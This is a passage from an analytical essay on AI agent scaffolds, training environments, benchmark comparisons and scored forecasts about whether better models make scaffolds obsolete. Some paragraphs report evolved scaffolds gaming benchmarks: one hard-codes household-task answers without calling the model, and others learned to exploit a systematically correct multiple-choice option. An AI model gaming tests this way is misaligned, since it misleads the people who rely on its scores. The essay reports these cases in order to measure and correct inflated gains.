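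If training on one kind of task also improved other kinds, the same amount of human work could produce much more improvement. Rane said there is proof that "some amount of generalization happens", but that there are "fundamental limitations". An environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Rane and the founder both work for companies that sell environments, which would sell fewer if a handful were enough for everything. The limited evidence from outside the industry isn't much more encouraging. When Ye and colleagues trained one small model on spreadsheets, apps and chemistry together, it did worse on average than three separately trained versions.

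Buyers seem to count on some transfer. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories wanted tasks that draw on common skills, which makes sense only if practice on one task helps with another. Kang's point about rising spending is also weaker than it looks. Laboratories might buy more data because each purchase improves the model widely, or because they are attempting harder work, and spending alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

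### Environments that software builds

The objection would lose much of its force if software could build the environments, and for coding it partly can. SWE-rebench starts from 450,000 proposed changes to open-source projects. A language model works out how to install each project, and the pipeline runs the tests and keeps 21,336 tasks, just under 5%. SWE-smith creates new bugs in working projects, for example by removing a loop or asking a model to introduce a subtle error, and keeps those that break at least one existing test. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

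These pipelines need little new labour, but they depend on people having already found bugs, fixed them and written tests. SWE-smith can create many bugs in one project, but only where existing tests can detect them. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are buying defunct start-ups just for their private code, which suggests that the supply of good material is limited.

In the 2025 InSTA project, a language model wrote tasks for 150,000 real websites, and the researchers kept agents' successful attempts for training. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way outperformed models with 235 billion at navigating websites. This is encouraging for generated tasks, though the small model was tested on the same kind of work it had practised.

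Training environments for office work are harder to build automatically. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people make many useless environments by having an AI write a copy of a website and not removing the bugs. Some companies are trying to have models write rubrics, but Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that laboratories still mainly used rubrics written by people. In September, Snorkel's experts were still designing the tasks and rubrics, while AI did much of the checking. Snorkel sells both human input and automation, and its chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all useful training data will need some of each for the foreseeable future.

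Better models can build more of the environment themselves. ChinaTalk suggests that a developer might eventually use GPT-6 Astra to make a slide-making environment instead of buying one. But as models improve, experts in some fields find it much harder to write problems that the models can't solve, Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*.

Erdil and colleagues go further and predict that human work will grow along with computation because the two are complements. They argue that a laboratory that spends $2,400 on computation for a task would be foolish to spend only $100 on writing it. In August 2025 they expected laboratories to pay a few thousand dollars a task within about a year. Some months later, Barber and Denain reported a range that was still mostly below that, but their figures came too early to settle the prediction. If Erdil and colleagues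 are right, environment-building fits the bitter lesson badly, because each increase in computation would need a matching increase in labour.

### A test of what the work scales with

Spending can give a rough indication of the balance between human work and computation. ForkLog puts OpenAI's planned budget for experts and environments at $8 billion by 2030, eight times the 2025 figure. If the company's research computing kept doubling every year until then, it would grow 32-fold, and human work would fall from about a tenth of the cost of computation to under 3%. A falling share would fit Sutton's argument, which doesn't require human work to disappear, provided that models kept improving. But continued doubling is a large assumption, and a company's budget isn't enough to show what would have happened with less human work.

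An experiment could answer the question more directly. Researchers would train two copies of the same model, starting both on the same set of perhaps 1,000 expert-written tasks with graders. Software would then generate all further tasks for one copy, checking them and discarding bad ones, while experts would keep writing new tasks for the other. The researchers would increase the computation for both copies tenfold several times, and after each increase test them on kinds of work that neither had practised. New experts would mark the results so that tricks that fooled the training graders would earn no credit.

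If the first copy kept up with the second through several increases, environment-building would scale with computation. If it levelled off while the second kept improving, or if the experts rejected a growing share of its apparent successes, human labour would still be the limit.

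## Published scaffolds and academic research on agents

Few university groups can afford to train large models. Writing a scaffold around someone else's model is much cheaper, and many academic papers on agents since 2023 present scaffolds of this kind. If scaffolds become obsolete quickly, the findings in these papers may also become outdated.

### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

SWE-agent, which a Princeton group published in 2024, was built around the idea that a model needs its own kind of interface to a computer, just as people need a screen and a mouse. Its README, *SWE-agent*, lists the features that the researchers found most helpful:

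- A file viewer shows the model 100 lines at a time.
- A search command lists only the files that contain a match, because showing the text around each match confused the model.
- A linter, a program that checks code for errors, rejects any edit that breaks the syntax.
- When a command prints nothing, the scaffold tells the model that the command ran successfully.

The researchers reported that an agent without such an interface did much worse. Each feature made up for something that the models of 2024 did badly.

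Agentless, from the same year, gave the model much less freedom by following a fixed sequence of steps. With GPT-4o, it solved 194 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-agent solved 116, according to figures that Guo and colleagues collected. A fixed pipeline may well have been the better design for that model.

A year after SWE-agent, the same team released mini-SWE-agent, which drops all of the special tools. According to its README, models had improved so much in that year that a useful agent no longer needed many of the older features. The team recommends the small version as the default, especially for people who train models and don't want them to overfit to one scaffold. It still recommends SWE-agent to people who want to experiment with tools or ways of handling the history.

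Chung complained that researchers get little credit for removing structure, so this is a rare case of a group publicly discarding most of its own design. The README cites a score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified to support the decision, but it doesn't compare the two scaffolds with the same model. Guo and colleagues' figures allow something close to that comparison, and there the old tools still helped a little. Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2% in a version of SWE-agent with shell and editing tools, and 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

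### The spread between published scaffolds

Guo and colleagues' table can also be used to check whether the choice of scaffold matters less with better models. They report a range of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and 73.2% to 77.6% for "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5". The second range mixes two models, so separating them helps.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
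| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% (SWE-agent with tools) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 73.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 |

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet row leaves out a 33.6% entry for SWE-agent from June 2024, which seems to have used an earlier version of the model. The table also leaves out scores that companies reported with their own private scaffolds, such as Anthropic's 80.9% for Opus 4.5.

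The spread shrinks, but mostly between the first two rows. The last row depends on the reasoning setting. mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% with a medium amount of reasoning, and using the lower score would make the difference 3.2 points. The benchmark's faulty tests also left little room for a scaffold to help.

Differences between scaffolds are much larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of 89 command-line tasks that LangChain used. Guo and colleagues compared the 20 models on its leaderboard that had results in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 13.6 points. GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex CLI. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in Meta-Harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI to 80.2% in TongAgents.

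These results count against the middle claim, that scaffolds as a class matter less over time, but they come from separate submissions rather than an experiment. The best of many entries will look good partly by luck, and entrants can tune their scaffolds on the public tasks. Entrants can also use more tokens. In a typical attempt with Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness sent the model about 755,000 tokens, while the scaffold Terminus 2, which scored 62.9%, sent about 79,000.

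### Five scaffolds around one model

A new scaffold could be worth publishing even without a higher total score if it lets the same model solve different problems. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, compared five leading open-source scaffolds on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, all with GPT-4o. Together, the scaffolds solved 184 problems. The best one solved 147, and only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the scaffold steers the model toward different solvable problems, and that the 37 problems the best scaffold missed but another solved are "scaffold-fixable".

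They don't report what happens when one scaffold runs five times, though, and a model's results vary from run to run. A scaffold that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Five runs of the same scaffold would therefore also solve only partly overlapping sets of problems.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be on a different benchmark. It tested one fixed scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks. Averaged over three models, the scaffold solved 67.6% of the tasks in one run and 82.0% in at least one of five runs. A single run thus missed about 18% of what five runs solved, close to the 20% that the best scaffold in Hao and colleagues' comparison missed of what the five scaffolds solved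 between them. Chance could therefore plausibly account for most of the 37 problems that scaffold missed, though the benchmarks and models differ, so this isn't proof. The other four scaffolds missed 65 to 82 of the 184 problems, which is probably too many for chance alone and suggests that they were worse.

The rest of Hao and colleagues' paper is about having a model design the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 reads records of an agent's attempts on about 20 tasks and rewrites the agent's scaffold, which the researchers then test on other tasks. With GPT-5 mini as the agent, the redesigned scaffolds averaged 66.2% over 13 sets of tasks, compared with 60.1% for the best human-designed method. On the two sets of real bug reports, the gain over the human-designed methods was less than two points. When GPT-5 mini also did the redesigning, the results were worse than the human designs in most areas.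 So a strong model can do some of the work of scaffold research, at least when the agent it designs for is weaker.

### Comparing gains with repeated sampling

An elaborate scaffold often calls the model more times than a simple one, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget. Wang and colleagues did this for scaffold evolution, in which a model repeatedly revises a scaffold after seeing how it performed. Every method got five attempts per task. In one version of the comparison, the agent did not learn whether an attempt had succeeded, and the model had to pick its own best answer. In the other, the benchmark's tests were available.

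| Average of three models | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one run | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original scaffold, best of five runs | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Evolved scaffold, one run | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Evolved scaffold, any of five runs | – | 79.0% |

Plain repetition scored higher both times. The gap between 82.0% and 69.7% exaggerates its advantage, because the 82.0% comes from using the tests to choose among five attempts and the 69.7% comes from a single attempt. Comparing 82.0% with 79.0% is fairer. Unlike repetition, the search for a good scaffold happens only once, and later tasks benefit without further searching. But here the improvement was only about two points, or two tasks out of 89, and Wang and colleagues found that it carried over poorly to tasks outside the search.

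Scaffold evolution did better on long games with unfamiliar rules, where the score gives steady feedback. At the same budget, the model scored 80% higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it revised the scaffold separately for each game than when it kept one scaffold and revised its own attempts. The gain was 11% on another set of games.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) divides a scaffold's gain into three parts. For example, the original scaffold might score 40% and the evolved one 60%. The researchers give the original as much computation as the evolved one uses, such as by running it several times and taking a majority vote. If it then scores 46%, 6 of the 20 points gained come from extra computation. They also remove any tricks in the evolved scaffold that work only on this benchmark. If its score drops to 50%, another 10 points come from overfitting. The real improvement is then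 at most the remaining 4 points, because the AI agent and the human reviewer who look for tricks can miss some.

They applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system, of which 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

The most extreme case was in ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. The scaffold evolved for a model with 0.8 billion parameters grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task in the search set without ever calling the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had written the code, which contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, along with fixed recipes, such as using the fridge to cool something. It is a pure example of the built-in knowledge that Sutton describes.

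Testing on new questions from the same benchmark doesn't always expose such tricks. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search had an option saying that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. This option was right every time, and all three evolution systems learned to choose it. On the separate test questions, one evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 that had this option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't.

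The real software problems in SWE-bench Verified were harder to exploit. In the five significant cases, 54% to 100% of the gain remained after the deductions. But two of the five evolved scaffolds did worse than the original on new tasks. Evolution produced no gain on this benchmark for Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study.

Both studies are about scaffolds written by software. When people study a scaffold's failures on a benchmark, edit it and report the new score on the same tasks, they follow the same procedure more slowly, so their papers need the same checks. A paper that reports only a higher score obtained with more computation gives little reason to believe its design would help anyone else.

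### The case against writing scaffold papers

In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025), a co-author of ReAct and SWE-agent, argues that RL finally generalises, so that one recipe of large-scale training, reasoning and RL now works for software engineering, creative writing and Olympiad mathematics. He warns academics that if they spend months on a clever method for one task, the next general model will overtake it without targeting that task. He makes an exception for work that questions an assumption the recipe depends on.

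Yao therefore expects research to move from solving problems to defining them, an era in which "evaluation becomes more important than training". He wants benchmarks that are closer to real work. In most current ones, an agent gets a task and works alone until the end, whereas a real assistant has to ask its user questions along the way. Benchmarks also treat tasks as unrelated, while an employee does them one after another and learns from each. Yao thinks that agents clearly need long-term memory and that academia lacks benchmarks that show this.

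Most scaffolds hold their lead only briefly, which supports his warning. By the shelf-life formula, the leads on SWE-bench Verified in early 2025 lasted two to three months, less time than many conferences take to review a paper.

Benchmarks last longer, but they also become obsolete. Epoch AI gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written in late 2023, which models took about two years to master. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI argues that text-only questions that are easy to grade and take an expert a few hours no longer challenge the best models, so a new benchmark has to give up at least one of these properties. Longer tasks and harder grading cost more, and a small university group could lose the advantage that makes Yao's advice attractive.

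### What scaffold research can still offer

A scaffold paper can remain useful after its score is out of date. Nobody seems to have measured for how long, and published scores are a poor guide because researchers stop running old scaffolds. Guo and colleagues' table reports results for Agentless with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 but no later models, so it can't show when the fixed pipeline stopped helping. Rerunning a few well-known scaffolds with each new model would show this fairly cheaply.

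One lasting contribution of academic research may be a stock of designs. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) point out that there are too many possible designs to try, and that developers of agents for sensitive work often have little data to test them on. They propose borrowing from theories of the mind and older AI algorithms. Their examples include a planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning. It uses separate model calls to break down the task, propose actions, watch for errors, predict results, judge them and coordinate the rest. It did well on planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

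Some agent templates build in people's ideas of how they think, which Sutton warned against. Liu and colleagues describe a reasoning model as a template with a single part, which is roughly what believers in the bitter lesson expect the six-part planner to become. Templates based on search algorithms are less open to this criticism, since they can use more computation as it becomes available. Liu and colleagues also value being able to see what each part of an agent does, and a better model doesn't necessarily provide that.

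Knowledge of how agents fail may also stay useful after the scaffold that revealed it is obsolete. Hao and colleagues noticed that agents on SWE-bench often commit their changes before submitting, which leaves an empty submission for the grader. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%. They also saw data-science agents judge a model by its accuracy on its training data. Newer agents may make neither mistake, but both are good candidates for a benchmark or a training task.

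Scaffolds can also supply training material. Ye and colleagues trained a small model to work in a minimal scaffold, using corrections guided by more elaborate ones. An academic group could publish a scaffold with records of its successes and failures, and a laboratory could train a model on them so that it no longer needed the scaffold.

The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues suggest another role for groups without large training budgets, which is to compare scaffolds with a simple one given an equal budget. Neither study required training a model, and the comparison will still be a sensible test when all of the models in them are obsolete.

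## Predictions made since 2022 and how they turned out

Yao warns that the next general model will overtake a clever method. People on both sides of the scaffold dispute have made similar predictions since 2023, and some are now old enough to check.

### Rules for scoring

Most of these forecasts come from podcasts, comment threads and newsletters, where people don't try to be precise. These rules turn them into something checkable:

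- A forecast counts only if its author made it before the outcome was known. Cherny's remark in 2026 that a year earlier he would have given the terminal three more months doesn't count.
- The forecast's own deadline applies, and "soon" means within a year. If a forecast has no deadline and hasn't come true, the verdict is "too early".
- "Partly" means that a substantial part came true and another part didn't. "Unknown" means that the evidence at hand doesn't settle it.
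- The cut-off is November 2026. A forecaster's later admission of error is evidence, but it doesn't decide the verdict.

The second rule is generous to people who give no dates, because it can never mark them wrong.

### Readable parts or reinforcement learning

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a post on the forum LessWrong about whether to share information on what language models can do. He described language-model agents as systems whose parts each do a task people can understand and pass along results people can read. He thought progress on such agents was good for safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, disagreed in the comments about how people would build agents.

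Habryka thought that splitting a task among several model calls hardly ever beat a good prompt, and gave AutoGPT as an example of a system that didn't work. He expected developers to teach agents to plan over long periods by training them with RL in complicated, game-like environments. Another commenter objected with Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well. Its developers had found that removing parts of its scaffold made it perform worse. Habryka accepted the example, but guessed that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would rely mainly on RL and add a little scaffolding that wasn't very important.

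His main forecast was right, as laboratories now spend heavily on training environments. Christiano had guessed that training on whole tasks would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those from training on human ratings. Reasoning models proved him wrong, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason at length through RL alone.

Christiano was more accurate about what trained agents would look like. He predicted that they would still reason in steps people could at least superficially follow, break tasks into understandable pieces and use tools made for people. This fits agents that write out their reasoning, keep to-do lists and type commands into a terminal. He also expected a growing gap between the answers a model gives instantly and those it reaches with written reasoning, tools and smaller subtasks. Agents now work for hours on jobs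 that no single reply could complete.

Habryka expected written reasoning to become a less faithful record of how models think, and other methods inside the network to take over. Much later, a commenter said this forecast had been largely falsified because models were still poor at multi-step reasoning without writing out the steps. Habryka replied that models already reason this way on all but the hardest questions. Written reasoning remains important for those, so it is too early to call his forecast right.

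Christiano gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among model runs that can't see each other's full history would obviously help about as much as written reasoning does. This hasn't clearly happened, since even the most useful subagents added only a few points on ProgramBench. But a single 50% forecast can't be right or wrong, and it would take dozens of such forecasts to judge whether Christiano's probabilities were good.

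The commenter who brought up Voyager predicted that, for many tasks, somebody would "hack together some scaffold monstrosity" that did them passably before a trained model did them well. The commenter thought the gap would probably close eventually but could last for a while. This happened on ARC-AGI-2, where Land's system led for a time, but not with general assistants, since no scaffold of 2023 made GPT-4 into one.

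The people most excited about scaffolds in 2023 made few predictions that can be checked. The closest is Yang and colleagues' view that AutoGPT was ready for practical use, which its poor GAIA results soon contradicted.

### Mollick's two essays

Ethan Mollick has made predictions on both sides. In July 2025, in One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, he compared two general agents. Manus was hand-built, with hundreds of lines of instructions, including some on how to write a to-do list. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent with reinforcement learning on the quality of finished work. Mollick asked both for a chart comparing the best human chess players with the best chess programs. Both produced one, but ChatGPT agent found more credible sources. When he asked for a working Excel file, ChatGPT agent's worked and Manus's had errors.

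He suspected that ChatGPT agent was far more likely than Manus to improve quickly, because it needed only more chips and examples while Manus needed more careful crafting. He didn't claim that ChatGPT agent was better overall. Testing his suspicion would require scores for both products on the same tasks over many months. Manus also ran on Claude, so it too improved whenever Anthropic trained a better model, which weakens the contrast.

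Over the following year Mollick wrote that people would have to manage agents by delegating work to them and specifying how to organise them. He expected this to require careful construction, like building a company, and to take time. In October 2026 he said in One Useful Thing that he had been wrong and had himself made the mistake the bitter lesson describes.

Besides OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, he relies on his own use of Codex. When he asked it to brainstorm ideas for his newsletter, in a mode that lets the model delegate, it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences (brainstormers, researchers and a panel of readers), it started thirteen. He stresses how little organising he had to do, but those few sentences still had a large effect on how the agents were organised. He doesn't say whether the thirteen agents had better ideas.

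Mollick's explanation is that much of management solves problems that come from employing people. Employees have goals of their own, keep information to themselves and need time to talk to each other, while agents don't compete for promotion. This is plausible for motives but less convincing for information, because Dochkina's agents did better in a fixed working order than with full freedom. The same experiments do support him on assigned roles. He also admits he doesn't know how self-organising agents would handle the long, unglamorous work that takes up most of an organisation's time. His original forecast was therefore partly wrong, and his retraction goes somewhat further than the evidence supports.

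### The fate of plan mode

Cherny's best-known forecast is about plan mode, the setting in which Claude Code proposes a plan before it edits anything. In the transcript *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, Garry Tan of Y Combinator asked whether users might not need to prompt so explicitly in six months, and Cherny answered, "Maybe in a month." Tan then applied the answer to plan mode. Cherny said that plan mode probably had a limited lifespan, although he started about 80% of his own sessions in it. People often misquote him as saying in February 2026 that plan mode would be unnecessary within a month.

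He described plan mode as a single sentence added to the prompt, asking the model not to write code yet. He had written the feature, in about half an hour, because users were already typing such requests. By then Claude Code could also switch to plan mode by itself, and his team wanted it to do so when a person would have.

After that month, plan mode spread. In March Google made its version available to every user by default (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, 2026). In April Anthropic added Ultraplan, which drafts the plan on Anthropic's servers while the user's terminal stays free (The Decoder, *Claude Code's new Ultraplan feature moves task planning to the cloud*). In May the note-taking company Notion gave its agent a plan mode. According to Notion's *Plan Mode* (2026), the agent asks clarifying questions first, because the results of a large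 change can drift when the user's intent is unclear.

However, Ronacher (2025), a programmer who doesn't use plan mode, noted in December that the coding agent Amp was removing its plan mode and that Pi had never had one.

Plan mode was still in Claude Code in November 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, users enter it with a keyboard shortcut or the command `/plan`. Claude then explores the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user approves. But new sessions now usually start in auto mode, in which Claude keeps working with few interruptions while a second model checks risky actions. So Cherny was wrong about the month if his answer covered plan mode, and it is too early to judge his prediction that plan mode would have a limited lifespan.

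Plan mode's survival doesn't show that Claude still needs a plan. Nadeem (2026), in *Plan mode is dead*, says plan modes have served two purposes, giving the agent precise enough instructions and helping people understand what they were building. She thinks better models are quickly making the first purpose obsolete. She considers the second more important than ever, but thinks plan modes serve it badly, particularly when someone runs many agents at once.

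One of Nadeem's own forecasts failed. Early in 2026 she believed that planning would become the most important part of building software with AI, and she launched a desktop coding app, Nuanced, on that belief. In September she wrote that the app's approach to planning had failed. One app can fail for many reasons, but the main AI coding products now make planning optional, which also counts against her forecast.

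### The growth of harness engineering

Engineers remained interested in scaffolds during 2026, which one might not have expected if models were about to outgrow them. Their work became known as harness engineering. OpenAI published *Harness engineering* in February, LangChain used the same term when writing about improving its agent, and researchers began testing systems that revise scaffolds automatically. Most of the controlled comparisons of scaffolds also date from 2026.

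In Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*, Cherny recalls that "prompt engineer" was one of the most popular job openings about a year earlier and that "context engineer" then took its place. He expects such waves to "come and go". Mint's *Stop prompting!* reported that in June 2026 he was himself promoting another, "loop engineering", in which agents write and revise the prompts for other agents. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud, listed the parts of an effective loop, including automations, written skills, connections to other software and subagents, all of which are parts of a scaffold.

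Cherny told Diana Hu, who interviewed him for Y Combinator, that commands for keeping an agent in a loop help but aren't necessary if the model has a hard task and a way to check its work. Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk he gave at Y Combinator, describes Opus 5 rewriting a codebase in another programming language over 11 days from a single prompt. Cherny said the model did better in some tests after Anthropic removed its old instructions. He advised developers to delete their custom settings every six months and restore a rule only when the model keeps failing without it.

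In the same talk he described 20 to 30 automated routines that maintain Anthropic's code every day and a feature that coordinates thousands of agents. These additions contradict the deletions less than they seem to, because the deleted text prescribed how the model should work, while the new features mostly give it more computation and more occasions to use it. They are still new code around the model, though, which is hard to reconcile with "no harness".

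A growing vocabulary is weak evidence about performance, because some of the new terms are labels for old work and companies that sell scaffolds have reasons to promote them. Product growth is also weak evidence. The release notes from Anthropic (2026) list about 60 additions to Claude Code and related products between 30 October and 10 November, but most of them concern billing, sign-in, permissions and administration. Controlled tests are better evidence against an early end to scaffolds. In tests on ProgramBench, for example, the strongest models gained the most from a scaffold.

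### The scores

In the table, "hand design" marks forecasts that human-designed structure or labour would remain important, and "training" marks forecasts that better models would replace it. Some of the forecasters would object to such simple labels.

| Who and when | Side | Forecast | Outcome by November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Hand design | The gap between instant answers and answers with reasoning, tools and subtasks will grow | Agents do long jobs that no single reply could complete | Right |
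| Christiano, 2023 | Hand design | Training on whole tasks will make little difference | It produced reasoning models | Wrong |
| Christiano, 2023 | Hand design | Trained agents will use readable steps and human tools | They write out reasoning and use command lines | Right |
| Habryka, 2023 | Training | Developers will train agents with RL in complicated environments | Laboratories spend heavily on such environments | Right |
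| Habryka, 2023 | Training | Scaffolds will be simple and not very important | Nearly true of bug repair with strong models, false of ProgramBench | Partly |
| Habryka, 2023 | Training | Reasoning inside the network will replace written reasoning | Written reasoning still helps on the hardest problems | Too early |
| LessWrong commenter, 2023 | Hand design | Scaffolds will do many tasks passably before trained models do them well | True of ARC-AGI-2, false of general assistants | Partly |
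| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Hand design | AutoGPT is ready for practical use | It answered about 5% of GAIA questions | Wrong |
| Yao, 2025 | Training | The next general model will overtake a clever method for one task | Land's scaffold led ARC-AGI-2 for 59 days | Right |
| Brown, June 2025 | Training | Models will eventually outgrow scaffolds | Scaffolds still help on some hard tasks, and he gave no deadline | Too early |
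| Mollick, July 2025 | Training | ChatGPT agent will probably improve faster than Manus | No like-for-like scores to judge by | Unknown |
| Erdil and colleagues, August 2025 | Hand design | Laboratories will pay a few thousand dollars per training task within about a year | The reported prices, mostly lower, predate the deadline | Unknown |
| Mollick, 2025–26 | Hand design | Groups of agents will need careful human organisation | Assigned roles did little, but a fixed order and task-specific subagents helped | Partly |
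| Nadeem, early 2026 | Hand design | Planning will become the most important part of building software with AI | Planning is an optional step in the main products | Wrong |
| Cherny, February 2026 | Training | Explicit prompting may be unnecessary in a month | Companies added new planning features that spring | Wrong |
| Cherny, February 2026 | Training | Plan mode has a limited lifespan | It still exists, but sessions usually start in auto mode | Too early |
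| Cherny, February 2026 | Training | The next model wipes out a scaffold's gain | True of most of Claude Code's prompt, false of OpenCode on ProgramBench | Partly |
| Starace, 2026 | Training | Better models will be less sensitive to the scaffold | The most capable Anthropic model gained most on GAIA's Level 2 | Wrong |

Two of the eight forecasts on the hand-design side were right and three were wrong. On the training side, two of ten were right and two were wrong. These totals don't show which side forecasts better, because the 18 forecasts are ones that people still remember or that happen to be in print, not a random sample. The verdicts also depend on wording. For example, if Cherny's "maybe" means his forecast doesn't count as wrong, the training side has only one clear failure.

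### Forecasts that can't fail

The clearer difference is that three of the training side's ten forecasts had no deadline and remain open. The most important is Brown's, who told Latent Space that developers would eventually move beyond scaffolds. The fact that developers still use scaffolds today doesn't refute this. Results on ARC-AGI-3 give some idea of how close his forecast is to coming true. In the same Standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than its predecessor, and switching it to the scaffold with better memory added another 37. The newer model added more than the better scaffold, as Brown would expect, but the scaffold's contribution was still large.

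Brown expected data for reinforcement fine-tuning to stay useful. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a company uses RL to adapt a model to its own work, and it can reuse the same data on the next model. This forecast is more useful than one dated only "eventually", because a company could check it at the next release.

Predictions that a scaffold is temporary are hard to disprove. If plan mode survives, Cherny's prediction that it will disappear can be defended by saying that its time hasn't come yet. People could also disagree about whether it has disappeared. When Claude enters plan mode without being asked, one person can say that the model has learned to plan and another that the scaffold's planner is still there. "No harness" is similarly ambiguous, since Brown allows tools and Zunic's stripped-down agent keeps its helper functions.

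People who defend scaffolds can avoid refutation in a similar way. Rajasekaran's view that useful scaffolding moves to harder work still holds when an old part becomes useless, as long as somebody finds a new part that helps on something else. To make the view testable, Rajasekaran would have to name the harder work in advance and predict how much the new part will add.

People also remember some forecasts better than others, especially conspicuous failures such as AutoGPT. Mollick and Nadeem both publicly gave up a belief in hand design, which makes a good story when the bitter lesson is popular, but teams that restore a deleted planner have less reason to write about it.

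A forecast that avoids these problems would name a model family, a benchmark, two scaffolds, a margin and a date. Someone who holds the middle claim could predict that by the end of 2027, the strongest Qwen model with thinking mode on will score within two points on ProgramBench in mini-SWE-agent of its score in the best published scaffold. Starace registered a forecast of this kind before running his tests, and it failed. It is more informative than most of the forecasts in the table because he couldn't reinterpret it afterwards.

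### The record of the three claims

The weak claim, that any fixed scaffold loses its advantage as models improve, has the best record. Yao's forecast came true on ARC-AGI-2, reasoning models replaced the multi-call systems that imitated reasoning, and Anthropic deleted most of Claude Code's prompt with no measurable loss. The claim has been wrong mostly about timing. Some scaffolds benefit from the next model and lose their advantage only with a later one. OpenCode, for example, has so far benefited on ProgramBench. For these scaffolds, Cherny's rule that the next model erases the gain puts the loss too early.

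The middle claim has a mixed record. Habryka's forecast that scaffolds wouldn't be very important is close to true when strong models repair reported bugs. It has so far failed when models rebuild whole programs, and Starace's registered prediction went against it on GAIA. Interest in harness engineering also grew during the years when the claim implied that scaffolds should matter less.

The strong claim has succeeded only in narrow cases so far, such as the early reasoning systems, and even there the agent kept its loop and tools. Cherny's is the only near-term deadline in the table that comes close to testing the claim, and it passed without the predicted change.
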